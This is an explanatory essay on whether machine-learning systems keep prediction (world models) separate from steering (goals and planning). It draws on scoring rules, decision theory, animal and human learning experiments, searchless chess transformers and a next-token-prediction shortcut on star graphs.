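# Prediction and steering as separate skills in machine-learning systems

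## Prediction, steering and the ways they can be separate

A system predicts when it assigns probabilities to what it will observe, including what would follow from an action it might take. It steers when it chooses actions that bring about a goal. Weather forecasting is almost pure prediction. A chess program steers toward checkmate, but to do so it also has to predict its opponent's replies. Researchers who study trained neural networks want to know how prediction and steering relate inside a single network. The network may have learned how its environment works and be able to use that knowledge for whatever goal it has, or it may only have memorised what to do in each situation. Its behaviour can look the same in both cases for a long time.

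### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and seeing how well it did. For example, suppose a small cart moves along a corridor of five rooms, numbered 1 to 5, with a charger in room 5. The room it is in is its *state*, and pressing one of its two buttons, left or right, is an *action*. The wheels slip one time in ten, so pressing right in room 2 takes the cart to room 3 with probability 0.9 and leaves it in room 2 with probability 0.1. These are *transition probabilities*, usually written P(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. The *goal* is to reach the charger in as few moves as possible. Designers usually pass a goal to the system as a reward, a number it receives after each action, such as −1 per move in this case. A *policy* is a rule that gives an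 action for each situation, or for each situation and goal. "Always press right" is a policy that works well for reaching the charger but fails if the goal is to fetch something from room 1.

The *value* of a state is a number for how well the system can expect to do from there. For the cart it is easiest to count the expected moves remaining, so that lower is better. Each room takes 1/0.9 presses on average, about 1.11, which puts room 2 about 3.33 moves from the charger. For any layout of rooms, the lowest expected count V obeys

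V(s) = 1 + minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), with V = 0 at the charger.

In that line, the probabilities P describe the building and would be the same if the cart were looking for a broom cupboard instead of the charger. The condition V = 0 at the charger sets where the cart should end up, and studying the corridor would not reveal that destination.

*Planning* means choosing an action by working out and comparing the consequences of possible actions, and the *planner* is the part of a system that does this. A *world model* is information in the system from which those consequences follow. It might be an explicit list of the P's or something less organized. In *model-based* training, the designers include an explicit component that predicts the environment. In *model-free* training, they leave it out, and the procedure adjusts the policy or the values directly from experience. Both labels describe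 what the designers set up before training, so a model-free network may still learn a world model in its weights.

The *training loss* measures how badly a network did on its examples, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes between input and output. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as which room the cart is in, from those activations. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the activations, made to see how the behaviour changes.

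### Why predictions have a right answer

The terms "prediction" and "steering" for the two parts of intelligence come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that building superhuman AI with present methods would end in human extinction. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the book's website, they define intelligence by the work it does, much as a physicist might count both a rocket motor and a hamster wheel as engines. By this definition, the stock market predicts short-run share prices and Stockfish, a chess program, steers chess games, even though their internal workings have almost nothing in common with each other or with a brain.

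What makes the two kinds of work different, on this account, is how anyone could grade them. Suppose a trainer rewards a forecasting system in proportion to the number it puts on whatever then happens. With no cap on the numbers, the system learns to put an astronomical one on everything. So the trainer requires the numbers to add up to 100 per cent, and the system still goes wrong. Let the likelier of two outcomes have a true chance of 0.8, and let the system report q for it and 1 − q for the other. Its average reward is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q, which only ever rises with q. An honest 80 per cent earns 0.68 on average and a false 100 per cent earns 0.8. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64 for the honest report, which leaves out the 0.2 × 0.2. The argument survives the slip.)

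If the trainer instead rewards the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the actual outcome, the average reward is 0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q). Its slope, 0.8/q − 0.2/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.8, so the honest report earns the highest average reward.

| Reported chance of the likelier outcome | Average linear score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.693 |
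| 70% | 0.62 | −0.526 |
| 80% (honest) | 0.68 | −0.500 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.545 |
| 99% | 0.794 | −0.929 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

Reporting the true chance maximises the average logarithmic score, whether that chance is 0.8 or any other value. Other rules have this property too, such as one that penalises the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, only the logarithm also gives the same total score whether the trainer asks one big question or several small ones. If a system gives a blue sky a probability of 0.8, and dry ground 0.9 given a blue sky, then it gives "blue and dry" 0.72, and ln 0.72 = ln 0.8 + ln 0.9. Language models get their basic training on this score. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next word or piece of a word in the text.

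Forecasts are all checked against the same reality, so two systems that start from the same information should come to agree as they improve. Any model that gets good at forecasting the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky will predict blue, grey or black, whatever technology it uses. If it still makes a particular mistake, more data and computing power may well remove the mistake without anyone diagnosing it.

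Skill at steering does not make people want the same outcome. Two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides of a war. An observer therefore has to know someone's goal before grading their steering. For example, whether a pineapple pizza on the table counts as a success depends on whether the person likes pineapple. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that much of the skill carries over from one goal to another, since a driving instructor can teach a pupil without knowing where the pupil will want to drive. But the skill does not determine the goal, so a system can become far more capable without its goals moving towards anything its makers would like.

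The convergence has two limits that matter when examining a real network. Two good predictors can agree in their forecasts without storing information in the same form, or in any form a person could find. The score also covers only forecasts that can be checked against what happens. A planner needs to predict what would happen if the cart pressed left, but if the cart always presses right, no observation ever tests that forecast. A system can score very well on everything it observes and still be very bad at predicting the results of actions it never takes.

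### What the expected-utility theorems prove

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. In their rough paraphrase, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilistic beliefs plus a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to show how they trade off. They illustrate the inefficient case with Aesop's fox, who cannot reach the grapes and concludes that they were sour. His failure at steering has affected his prediction of how the grapes taste. If he later refuses the same grapes when a rabbit offers to fetch them for almost nothing, then either he wasted effort jumping for them earlier or he is now passing up a meal he wants.

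It's a good illustration, but the theorem is about something narrower. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences among lotteries, options that yield various prizes with stated probabilities. They imposed four conditions:

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
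3. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: mixing the same third option into two lotteries, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.

They proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility u times its probability. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

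Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Amsterdam below one in Bangkok, and Bangkok below Cardiff, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 0.75. The lottery's probabilities are given, so the holidaymaker doesn't have to form any beliefs, and the theorem yields only a utility function. A mountaineer deciding whether to risk the summit, however, has to estimate the probability of a storm herself.

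The result that delivers beliefs as well is Leonard Savage's, from 1954. Savage's options are acts, and an act is a list of which outcome it yields in each state of the world. ("State" here means a fact outside the agent's control, such as the weather, and not the cart's position.) He laid down axioms on preferences among acts and showed that anyone who satisfies them behaves as if maximising

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

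where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s, P is a unique probability function and u is a utility function, again unique apart from zero and unit. The trick is less mysterious than it looks. Offer someone a prize if a coin lands heads, or the same prize if it lands tails. If she strictly prefers the first bet, she presumably thinks heads more likely, and enough comparisons of this sort pin down a whole probability function.

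Savage's theorem derives prediction and steering as two separate items from choices, but it assumes a good part of that separation from the start. Savage divides the world into states, which are the objects of belief, and outcomes, which are the objects of desire. He also requires an outcome's value not to depend on the state in which it occurs. Lemonade is nicer on a hot day, so the outcome has to be redefined as "lemonade in hot weather". The theory then requires a preference about an act that delivers "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold.

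Richard Jeffrey's rival theory does without the sorting. Beliefs and desires attach to the same propositions, and acts are propositions that the agent can make true. Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for it, but the theorem does not uniquely separate beliefs from desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same set of preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more probable. Richard Bradley restored uniqueness by adding conditional statements to the things an agent has preferences about, while James Joyce argues that nobody should have expected preferences alone to settle a person's beliefs. How much of the split between belief and desire an observer can recover from choices depends on the structure the observer assumes.

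The word "inefficient" also goes beyond what von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's establish. As Thornley (2023) points out in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, neither mentions waste, exploitation or dominated strategies (a strategy is dominated if another does at least as well in every respect the agent cares about and better in at least one). Those ideas come from separate arguments that defend the theorems' axioms. The best known is the money pump. An agent who starts with A and prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little for each swap and end up with A again and less money. An earlier essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, uses arguments of this kind and treats utility and probability as "a package deal".

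Thornley replies that the package needs completeness, and that an agent can lack it without losing anything. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Her preferences are then incomplete, because if she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. She can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. No expected-utility function represents her preferences, yet no one can exploit the gap in them to trade her down to a worse option, provided her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the trades in advance and she has some foresight about her own choices. The complete class theorem comes closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares need, because it links undominated policies to maximising expected utility under some probability distribution,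 but it too assumes complete and transitive preferences.

This seems to weaken the "must" in the paraphrase more than the distinction itself. The scoring argument doesn't depend on any of these theorems, including Savage's, because it relies on the fact that forecasts can be checked against the truth and destinations can't.

### From "as if" to inside the machine

An agent can satisfy every axiom without having separate parts for beliefs and desires. The theorems show that some pair of functions would account for the agent's choices, but not how the agent produces them, so a lookup table with sensible entries passes as easily as a mind that deliberates. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes using such results to test language models on finite sets of choices. He cautions that a pass would mean only that some probability function and some utility function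 fit the data, and that both "could be terrible".

Andrews adds that a model might state coherent probabilities and make coherent choices among goods, yet fail to connect the two. One test of this connection checks whether a set of investment choices jointly fits one probability function and one utility function, but as of August 2026 he had found nobody who had run it on a language model. The closest study is *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026), in which researchers ask a model for the probability that a patient has some condition and for a diagnostic decision, then check whether any rational agent making those decisions could hold those probabilities. Andrews reports that they found cases where none could. How closely a model resembles an expected-utility maximiser also varies with its training. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), models trained to reason tended towards rational choices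 under risk and were little affected by how the options were ordered or framed, while conversational models were markedly less rational and were swayed by both.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that real systems divide neatly into prediction and steering, partly because predicting well can require planning, as when a physicist designs an experiment. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of their book, objects that this hardly unites the two, since a weather model that can run experiments will forecast better but still not control the weather. Both points can be true, because one skill can depend on the other without being the same skill. Neither point establishes how a given network stores what it has learned.

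At least three different claims, then, can hide behind the statement that prediction and steering are separate in some system.

1. The system does two kinds of work, and they call for different grading. Observation grades the forecasts, and the actions have a grade only relative to a goal.
2. Someone who examines the system can recover two bodies of information from it, one about how the environment works and one about what the system steers towards.
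3. The system has two mechanisms that someone can change independently: a new goal leaves the world model as it was, and a corrected world model leaves the goal as it was.

Only the third makes prediction and steering *separable* in the sense that matters for reusing knowledge, and it does not follow from the others. For example, suppose the cart's wheels no longer slip and it uses a single table, which lists for each room and button how many moves to the charger will remain after the press. The cart presses the button with the lower number and stops at room 5.

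| Room | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (the cart stays put) | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |

Before each move, a display uses the same table to show which room the cart is about to enter. The entry for pressing right in room 2 is 2, and the only room two moves from the charger is room 3, so the display shows "3". The first claim holds because the forecasts are certain and always correct, which earns them a perfect logarithmic score of zero, whereas the trips count as good or bad only because somebody wants the cart at the charger. The second claim holds because every room is a different distance from the charger, so a reader could work out from the table where each button leads and see that the distances fall to zero at room 5.

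The third claim fails. If the owner moves the charger to room 1, there is no entry for "destination" to change. She has to compute a new table, and for that she needs the layout of the corridor, which the old table stores only in combination with the old goal. She also can't change a single fact about the building in isolation. If she installs a conveyor so that pressing right in room 2 lands the cart in room 4, five of the eight numbers change, including both numbers for room 1, although room 1 itself is the same as before. Rooms 2 and 3 are now equally far from the charger, so the reader can no longer tell them apart, which shows that the second claim held only because of the original layout. If she instead raises the original table's entry for "right" in room 3 from 1 to 4 to make the cart turn back there, the cart does turn back, but the table is then wrong about where the button leads.

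A cart that stored a list of where each button leads, plus a separate slot for its destination, would make the same trips and show the same room numbers as the cart with the table. Its owner could change the destination or correct a line of the list without changing the other. But this cart would have to work out a route from the list for each new destination, which the cart with the table never does.

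## What a separate world model and planner would gain

Working out a route for each new destination takes effort that the cart with the table avoids. The usual justification for that effort is generality. Yudkowsky and Soares's *The Road to Wanting*, another page on their book's website, compares two drivers. One memorises the turns for getting from A to B, such as a sharp left at the gas station. The other learns the street map and can plan trips she has never made. They argue that the memorised turns carry over to new trips much more slowly than the map does.

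### Two drivers on a grid

The size of the advantage is easy to see in a small example. Suppose a town has nine junctions in three rows of three, lettered A to I in reading order, with twelve two-way streets joining neighbouring junctions. One driver has a map of the streets. The other has a table of turns, with one entry for each pairing of a current junction with a different destination, which makes 9 × 8 = 72 entries. Her entries all follow one rule, which is to drive along the row to the destination's column and then up or down it.

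Now the council closes the street between A and B. The map's owner crosses out that street, but the table's owner has to change nine entries to "down". Six are at A, where she used to turn right for any destination in the middle or right-hand column. The other three are at B, where she used to turn left for any destination in the left-hand column. The remaining 63 entries still work. On a trip from C to A, for example, she drives left to B as before, then follows the new entry down and goes around the closed street.

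Only three entries send her along the street between A and D, in the left-hand column. But if that street closes and she changes the entry for getting from A to D to "right", she arrives at B, where the entry for D is "left", and she goes back and forth between A and B forever. She has to change three more entries as well, although none of them uses the closed street. Like the owner of the cart, she needs a map to repair her table.

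| Grid | Streets on the map | Turns in the table | Turns to change after closing one street in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 12 | 72 | 9 |
| 10 by 10 | 180 | 9,900 | 100 |
| n by n | 2n(n − 1) | n²(n² − 1) | n² |

The table is six times as long as the map in the small town and 55 times as long in the large one. A driver who has been along each of the 180 streets once could work out all 9,900 turns. He could also handle goals the table doesn't list, such as reaching F without passing the school at E, by ignoring that junction and searching again.

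The table is faster because she finds her turn in one look-up, while he has to search. A simple method is to note every junction one street away, then every junction one street beyond those, until the destination turns up. If he is crossing the large town from one corner to the opposite corner, he will note all 100 junctions before he finds it. One search outward from a destination gives the best turn towards it from every other junction, so 100 searches would fill the table. Filling the table once takes less work than searching for every trip if the streets stay the same for thousands of trips, but searching takes less work if he makes twenty trips a week and the streets change weekly.

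These counts overstate the map's advantage, because a neural network can interpolate instead of storing each turn separately, as a table would. The driver's habit of finishing the row first is one simple rule that produces all 9,900 turns. A network might learn it from a few hundred trips and then give correct turns for pairs it had never seen, without storing anything about individual streets. Even the closure between A and B adds only two exceptions, going down instead of right at A and down instead of left at B. The counts are therefore a worst case, and they apply better to an old town centre full of one-way lanes than to a regular grid.

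Someone would still have to teach the network the exceptions, or it would have to fail on enough trips to learn them. A language model had a similar problem. It gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan until researchers blocked 1 per cent of the streets, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*.

### Whether a little planning pays

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that the change from memorised policies to planning can be gradual, and that it is useful well before it is complete. Their first example is a thermostat that runs the heater indefinitely if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, because nothing in it predicts that the heater should raise the reading. In their next example, the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp leave a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checked inside. When he moved the cricket a few inches, she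 dragged it back and checked the burrow again. He reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions.

On this account, beavers can presumably go further and picture how adding twigs would affect a leak. A further argument is that larger brains use more energy, so if flexibility had brought no benefit until brains reached the human level, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's.

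The mouse's larger brain seems to have been worth having, but planning may not be the reason. A larger brain could also hold more scripts or support sharper senses, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the quicker wasp may only have had a slightly better set of if-then rules. The grid supports their claim better. A driver who has memorised her turns and knows the map only for the streets around A and B can find the detour there and rely on habit everywhere else, so even a partial map is useful. But it has to be accurate. If it leaves out a one-way sign, she may plan a route that gets her into trouble her old habits would have avoided.

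### Evidence from rats and people

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran rats through a maze once a day. One group found food in the goal box every day, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. According to Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze*, the rats first fed on day 11 did as well on day 12, after one meal in the maze, as those that had had eleven. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout while wandering without food, and used it once they had a reason to. If the unfed rats liked being lifted out of the maze, that reward might explain some learning before day 11, but it doesn't so easily explain the sudden improvement afterwards.

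Outcome devaluation tests the same idea by making a reward worse. A rat learns to press a lever for food. While the rat is away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn from pressing that the food is no longer worth the effort. If it presses less, it must be connecting the lever with the food and the food with its new, lower value. Rats can do this, but after very long training they tend to keep pressing anyway, so an action that an animal first takes to get an outcome can apparently become a habit.

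Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the two-step task to measure the balance in people (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). Seventeen people did 201 trials each. Each trial began with a choice between two options, labelled with Tibetan characters that meant nothing to the participants. Option 1 led to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen otherwise, and option 2 did the reverse. Each screen offered two more characters, and each character's probability of paying out money drifted slowly between 0.25 and 0.75.

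The revealing trials are those where someone picks option 1, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. Pure reinforcement favours picking option 1 again, because it ended in a reward. Planning favours option 2, because the win was on blue and option 2 is the usual way there. Suppose the best character on each screen seemed to pay out half the time, and the win raises the estimate for blue to 0.75. Then a planner works out:

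- option 1: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- option 2: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The participants did some of both. As a group, they tended to repeat a first choice that had ended in a win, but they also took account of whether the route to the win was the usual one. The effect of reward was reliably positive in 14 of the 17 people, and the signature of planning in 10. When Daw and colleagues modelled each person's choices as a weighted mixture, the median weights were 61 per cent reinforcement and 39 per cent planning. (Psychologists call the two strategies model-free and model-based. Here the labels describe how a person chooses, and nobody set up the person's training.)

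The team also scanned the participants' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers associate with reinforcement, reflected both kinds of evaluation, in proportions that matched each person's choices. The team had expected this activity not to reflect the structure of the task. One explanation they offer is that planning trains habits, since a reinforcement system could store the actions a planner selects and later repeat them without further planning.

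The result is not always evidence of planning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) showed in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* that, in some modified versions of the task, agents that use only reinforcement produce the pattern usually credited to planning.

It is also unclear why anyone would plan in the original version. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated agents with eleven different mixtures of the two strategies, from no planning to only planning, and found that the mixture made essentially no difference to the money won. For example, if the best character pays out 60 per cent of the time on pink and 40 per cent on blue, the better first choice wins 54 per cent of the time and the worse one 46 per cent. Even perfect knowledge gains only eight percentage points, and a participant has to estimate the drifting probabilities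 from single wins and losses. When Kool and colleagues built a version in which planning did earn more, people planned more without being told to. This suggests that people respond, at least roughly, to how much planning adds to their winnings.

### A halfway case: the successor representation

None of these three experiments shows that the rats or people worked out routes at the moment of choice. Peter Dayan described another possibility in 1993, the *successor representation*. For each action in each state, the system stores how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards if it goes on behaving as usual. In symbols,

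M(s, a, s′) = expected discounted number of later visits to s′ after action a in state s,

where "discounted" means that visits further in the future count for less. The system separately stores R(s′), the reward for being in s′, and values an action by

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · R(s′), summed over all s′.

For example, a van driver at a depot can take the hill road to the bakery or the river road to the market. Ignoring the discount, she stores one expected visit to the bakery for the hill road and one to the market for the river road. The bakery pays £10 per delivery and the market £2, so she takes the hill road. If the two customers swap rates, she multiplies the same counts by the new rewards and switches to the river road without further practice or search.

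Then the council rearranges the roads, so that the chapel leads to the market and the mill leads to the bakery. A colleague drops her at the chapel one day and at the mill the next, and she sees where each road now goes. If she had a map, she would correct two roads and plan again from the depot. With stored counts, she corrects the counts for the chapel and the mill, but she still uses the old counts for the depot and takes the river road, which no longer leads to the market. Those counts stay wrong until she drives the whole way from the depot again. Her counts also depend on her habits. A junction she never visits has a count of zero, so a large reward placed there adds nothing to the value of any road.

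The successor representation therefore adapts to new rewards but not to new routes. A rat that had built up such counts while wandering would improve as soon as food appeared in the goal box, and would stop pressing a lever for spoiled food. In the two-step task, someone who had stored "70 per cent pink, 30 per cent blue" would look like a planner, because those probabilities never change. The experiments are good evidence that animals and people keep predictions separate from rewards, but weaker evidence that they plan. To distinguish stored counts from planning, an experimenter has to change where the actions lead.

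### The case for doing without

The idea that a mind should have a model of the world is older than AI. According to Quanta Magazine, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote that "the world is its own best model," had given up on the idea.

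*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) argued that AI research had stalled over the problem of representation. The standard design used separate units for jobs like perception and planning, which communicated through internal descriptions of the world. Brooks instead built robots from activities that ran in parallel, each connected directly to sensors and motors. One activity might steer the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander. His robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. A robot like this can look to see where the chairs are, so it doesn't need a record of their positions that has to be updated whenever someone moves one.

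Brooks's objection to representation was narrower than his title suggests. *Intelligence without Representation*, a 2020 retrospective under the same name, quotes him remarking that critics often took him to want no representation at all. In the passages it quotes, he objects to objective models that track individual things, and to the belief that a system stores knowledge independently of how it acquired it. The driver with the map does have knowledge stored that way. Brooks's approach works best when the relevant fact is visible at the moment of acting. A driver without a map can avoid a closed street if she sees the barrier from the junction, but if the barrier is three streets further on, she needs to know about it already.

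In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), AI researcher Beren Millidge grants that a system with a separable world model, planner and reward function would be the most flexible, but argues that planning in full at every step takes a great deal of computation. Model-free training usually *amortises* this computation, meaning that it is done during training and leaves a policy or a set of values that the system can use afterwards with little further computation. The resulting system is less flexible, as the cart with the table was.

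Millidge then applies the argument to the world model itself. A network that learns from only one reward ignores facts that don't affect that reward and cannot recover them later. To be ready for any goal, a system would have to keep all the information that some possible goal might need. In the town, a driver who only makes the airport run has no reason to learn the other 170-odd streets. Millidge concludes that complete separation is one end of a trade-off and that there is no reason to expect it by default. He thinks the slope of that trade-off will help determine whether advanced AI consists of a few general systems or many specialised ones.

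The title of Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* refers to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent system could have more or less any goal, and some readers thought he was denying it. The version he posted to a discussion forum distinguishes between building a system for any chosen goal and building one that can switch goals while running, and his argument about expense applies only to switching. One commenter added that large models trained on broad data already have a limited form of this flexibility, since they can pursue most goals a person might plausibly have. That fits the argument fairly well, because broad training data teaches a model things that a single reward wouldn't.

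### Chess without search

Chess is the strongest challenge to the idea that strong play requires explicit planning. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million games on the website Lichess, about 15 billion estimates in all. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, a transformer scores each legal move and picks the highest, without examining any sequence of future moves.

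The chess model built by Ruoss and colleagues reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, since new games soon reach new positions and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions in the tests had appeared in training. But its rating against other programs on Lichess was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may be poorly matched, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more heavily.

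They also compared it in a tournament with AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same approach. Those two programs normally combine a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
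| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search adds 478 Elo points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. A 440-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 93 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. The transformer is rated 412 points below its own teacher. Comparisons between programs are rougher because the programs differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive.

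The transformer sometimes lets an easy win slip, which would be very odd in a planner. When it is far ahead, several moves may all score close to 100 per cent, and because it has no record of its earlier moves, it can start towards one checkmate and then switch to another. To deal with this in online play, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all five scored above 99 per cent.

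The experiment shows that a network can learn much of what a planner works out, even in a game with far too many positions to list in a table. It doesn't show that strong play is possible without any planner, because the network learned from Stockfish's estimates, which took 8,864 days of computation, or about 24 years on a single processor. The network is like the habit that Daw and colleagues imagined, trained by a planner and then used without one. Although the transformer runs no explicit search, it could still carry out several steps of a calculation across its layers.

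In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár later tested how far the absorbed skill extends. They trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's best moves, leaving out every position that could only arise after a pawn had promoted to another piece, and then gave it unfamiliar boards.

| Boards | Legal moves | Moves among Stockfish's ten best |
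|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with extra promoted pieces | 99.6% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra promoted pieces | 97.2% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 88.8% |
| Invented boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 13.8% |

The network's knowledge of how the pieces move carried over well, but its skill at choosing moves did so unevenly. The Chess960 figure overstates that skill, since a starting position has only about twenty legal moves and ten of them count as a success. The network matched Stockfish's first choice 23 per cent of the time on those positions, against 56 per cent on ordinary ones. Mészáros and colleagues found it weaker than programs that search in full games of such variants, though the gap was smaller against Lichess users.

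They also tried Horde, a variant in which Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Standard Stockfish can't play it, because checkmate is its only aim, so they used a version with Horde built in. An explicit planner doesn't guarantee that the goal is easy to change, either.

Searchless networks have improved since 2024. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes several that play at up to human master strength, and identifies a network in the Chessformer family as the strongest. That network also learned from a search, by imitating how often the search examined each move. The same progress has helped engines that search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that its design added more than 100 rating points to Leela, which then beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments while still using search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April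 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on a scale for computer engines. These ratings aren't comparable with Lichess ratings.

### Which conditions favour which design

A memorised policy has the advantage when there are few goals, the environment doesn't change and decisions must be fast. It does better still when a planner can supply the answers during training. Chess meets all of these conditions. Its rules have been fixed for centuries, every game has the same goal, and Stockfish can label as many positions as the available compute allows.

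A separate world model and planner have an advantage when goals vary or when facts about the environment change one at a time, provided the model is accurate enough to plan with. Accuracy matters more for longer plans. If each predicted step has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, a ten-step plan has about a 60 per cent chance of being entirely right. A system that observes its environment again after each step, as Brooks's robots did, can recover from some of these errors, so planning works well when combined with repeated observation.

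Many successful systems combine the designs. Leela uses a trained network to judge positions quickly and a search to compare continuations. Researchers have also measured gains from planning in other engineered agents. They have also proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for an agent with one goal.

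## Why ordinary training may produce neither skill

Training may fail to produce a separate world model and planner even where they would be useful. An ability that would help only with goals absent from the training examples does not lower the training loss, so training does not reinforce it. And if a shortcut removes most of the loss early on, the remaining loss may be too small for the network to learn anything better.

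### A shortcut on star-shaped graphs

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a very small task that shows this happening. The task uses a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links, in which several arms of equal length spread out from a central node. The model receives the links in random order, along with the central node and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write out the route between them. The only real choice is which arm to enter.

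For example, suppose there are five arms of four nodes each, and every node has a random number from 0 to 99. The centre is 7, the goal is 54, and the arm that leads to the goal runs 30, 65, 9, 54. The model can easily find this arm without trying all five by working backwards from the goal. The link that ends at 54 starts at 9, the one that ends at 9 starts at 65, and the one that ends at 65 starts at 30. The model can then write the route from the centre to the goal.

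Language models usually learn by *teacher forcing*. At each position the model is given the correct answer so far, even if it would have written something else, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word, or in this case a node). When it predicts 65, it has already been given 30, so it can find the one link that starts at 30 and copy the other end. It can predict 9 and 54 the same way. This method fails only for 30, because five links start at the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from his trainer.

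A model that gives all 100 numbers equal probability has a loss of ln 100, or 4.61, on each of the four nodes after the centre, for a total of 18.42. A model that can follow an arm but not choose one has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, on the first node and no loss on the last three. The cheat therefore removes 91 per cent of the loss. After that, only the loss on the first node can train the model to trace an arm back from the goal.

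Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is a very hard way to learn it. Tracing back from 54 to 30 takes three look-ups, and the model improves on chance only if all three are right. With ten candidate operations for each look-up, the model would have 1,000 combinations to try, compared with 30 single operations if it got feedback on each look-up separately. The argument depends on the model having no prior tendency to repeat the same operation, because such a tendency would make the search much shorter.

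They trained three networks on 200,000 graphs and then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. Two were transformers: GPT-Mini, which started from scratch, and GPT-2 Large, which had already learned from ordinary text. The other was Mamba, which has a different architecture. These are the results with five arms:

| Network | Correct routes, standard training | Follows a randomly chosen arm to its end | Correct routes, answer hidden in training | Correct routes, written from the goal back |
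|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Mini | 19.1% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Large | 19.4% | 100% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Mamba | 20.2% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 99.1% |

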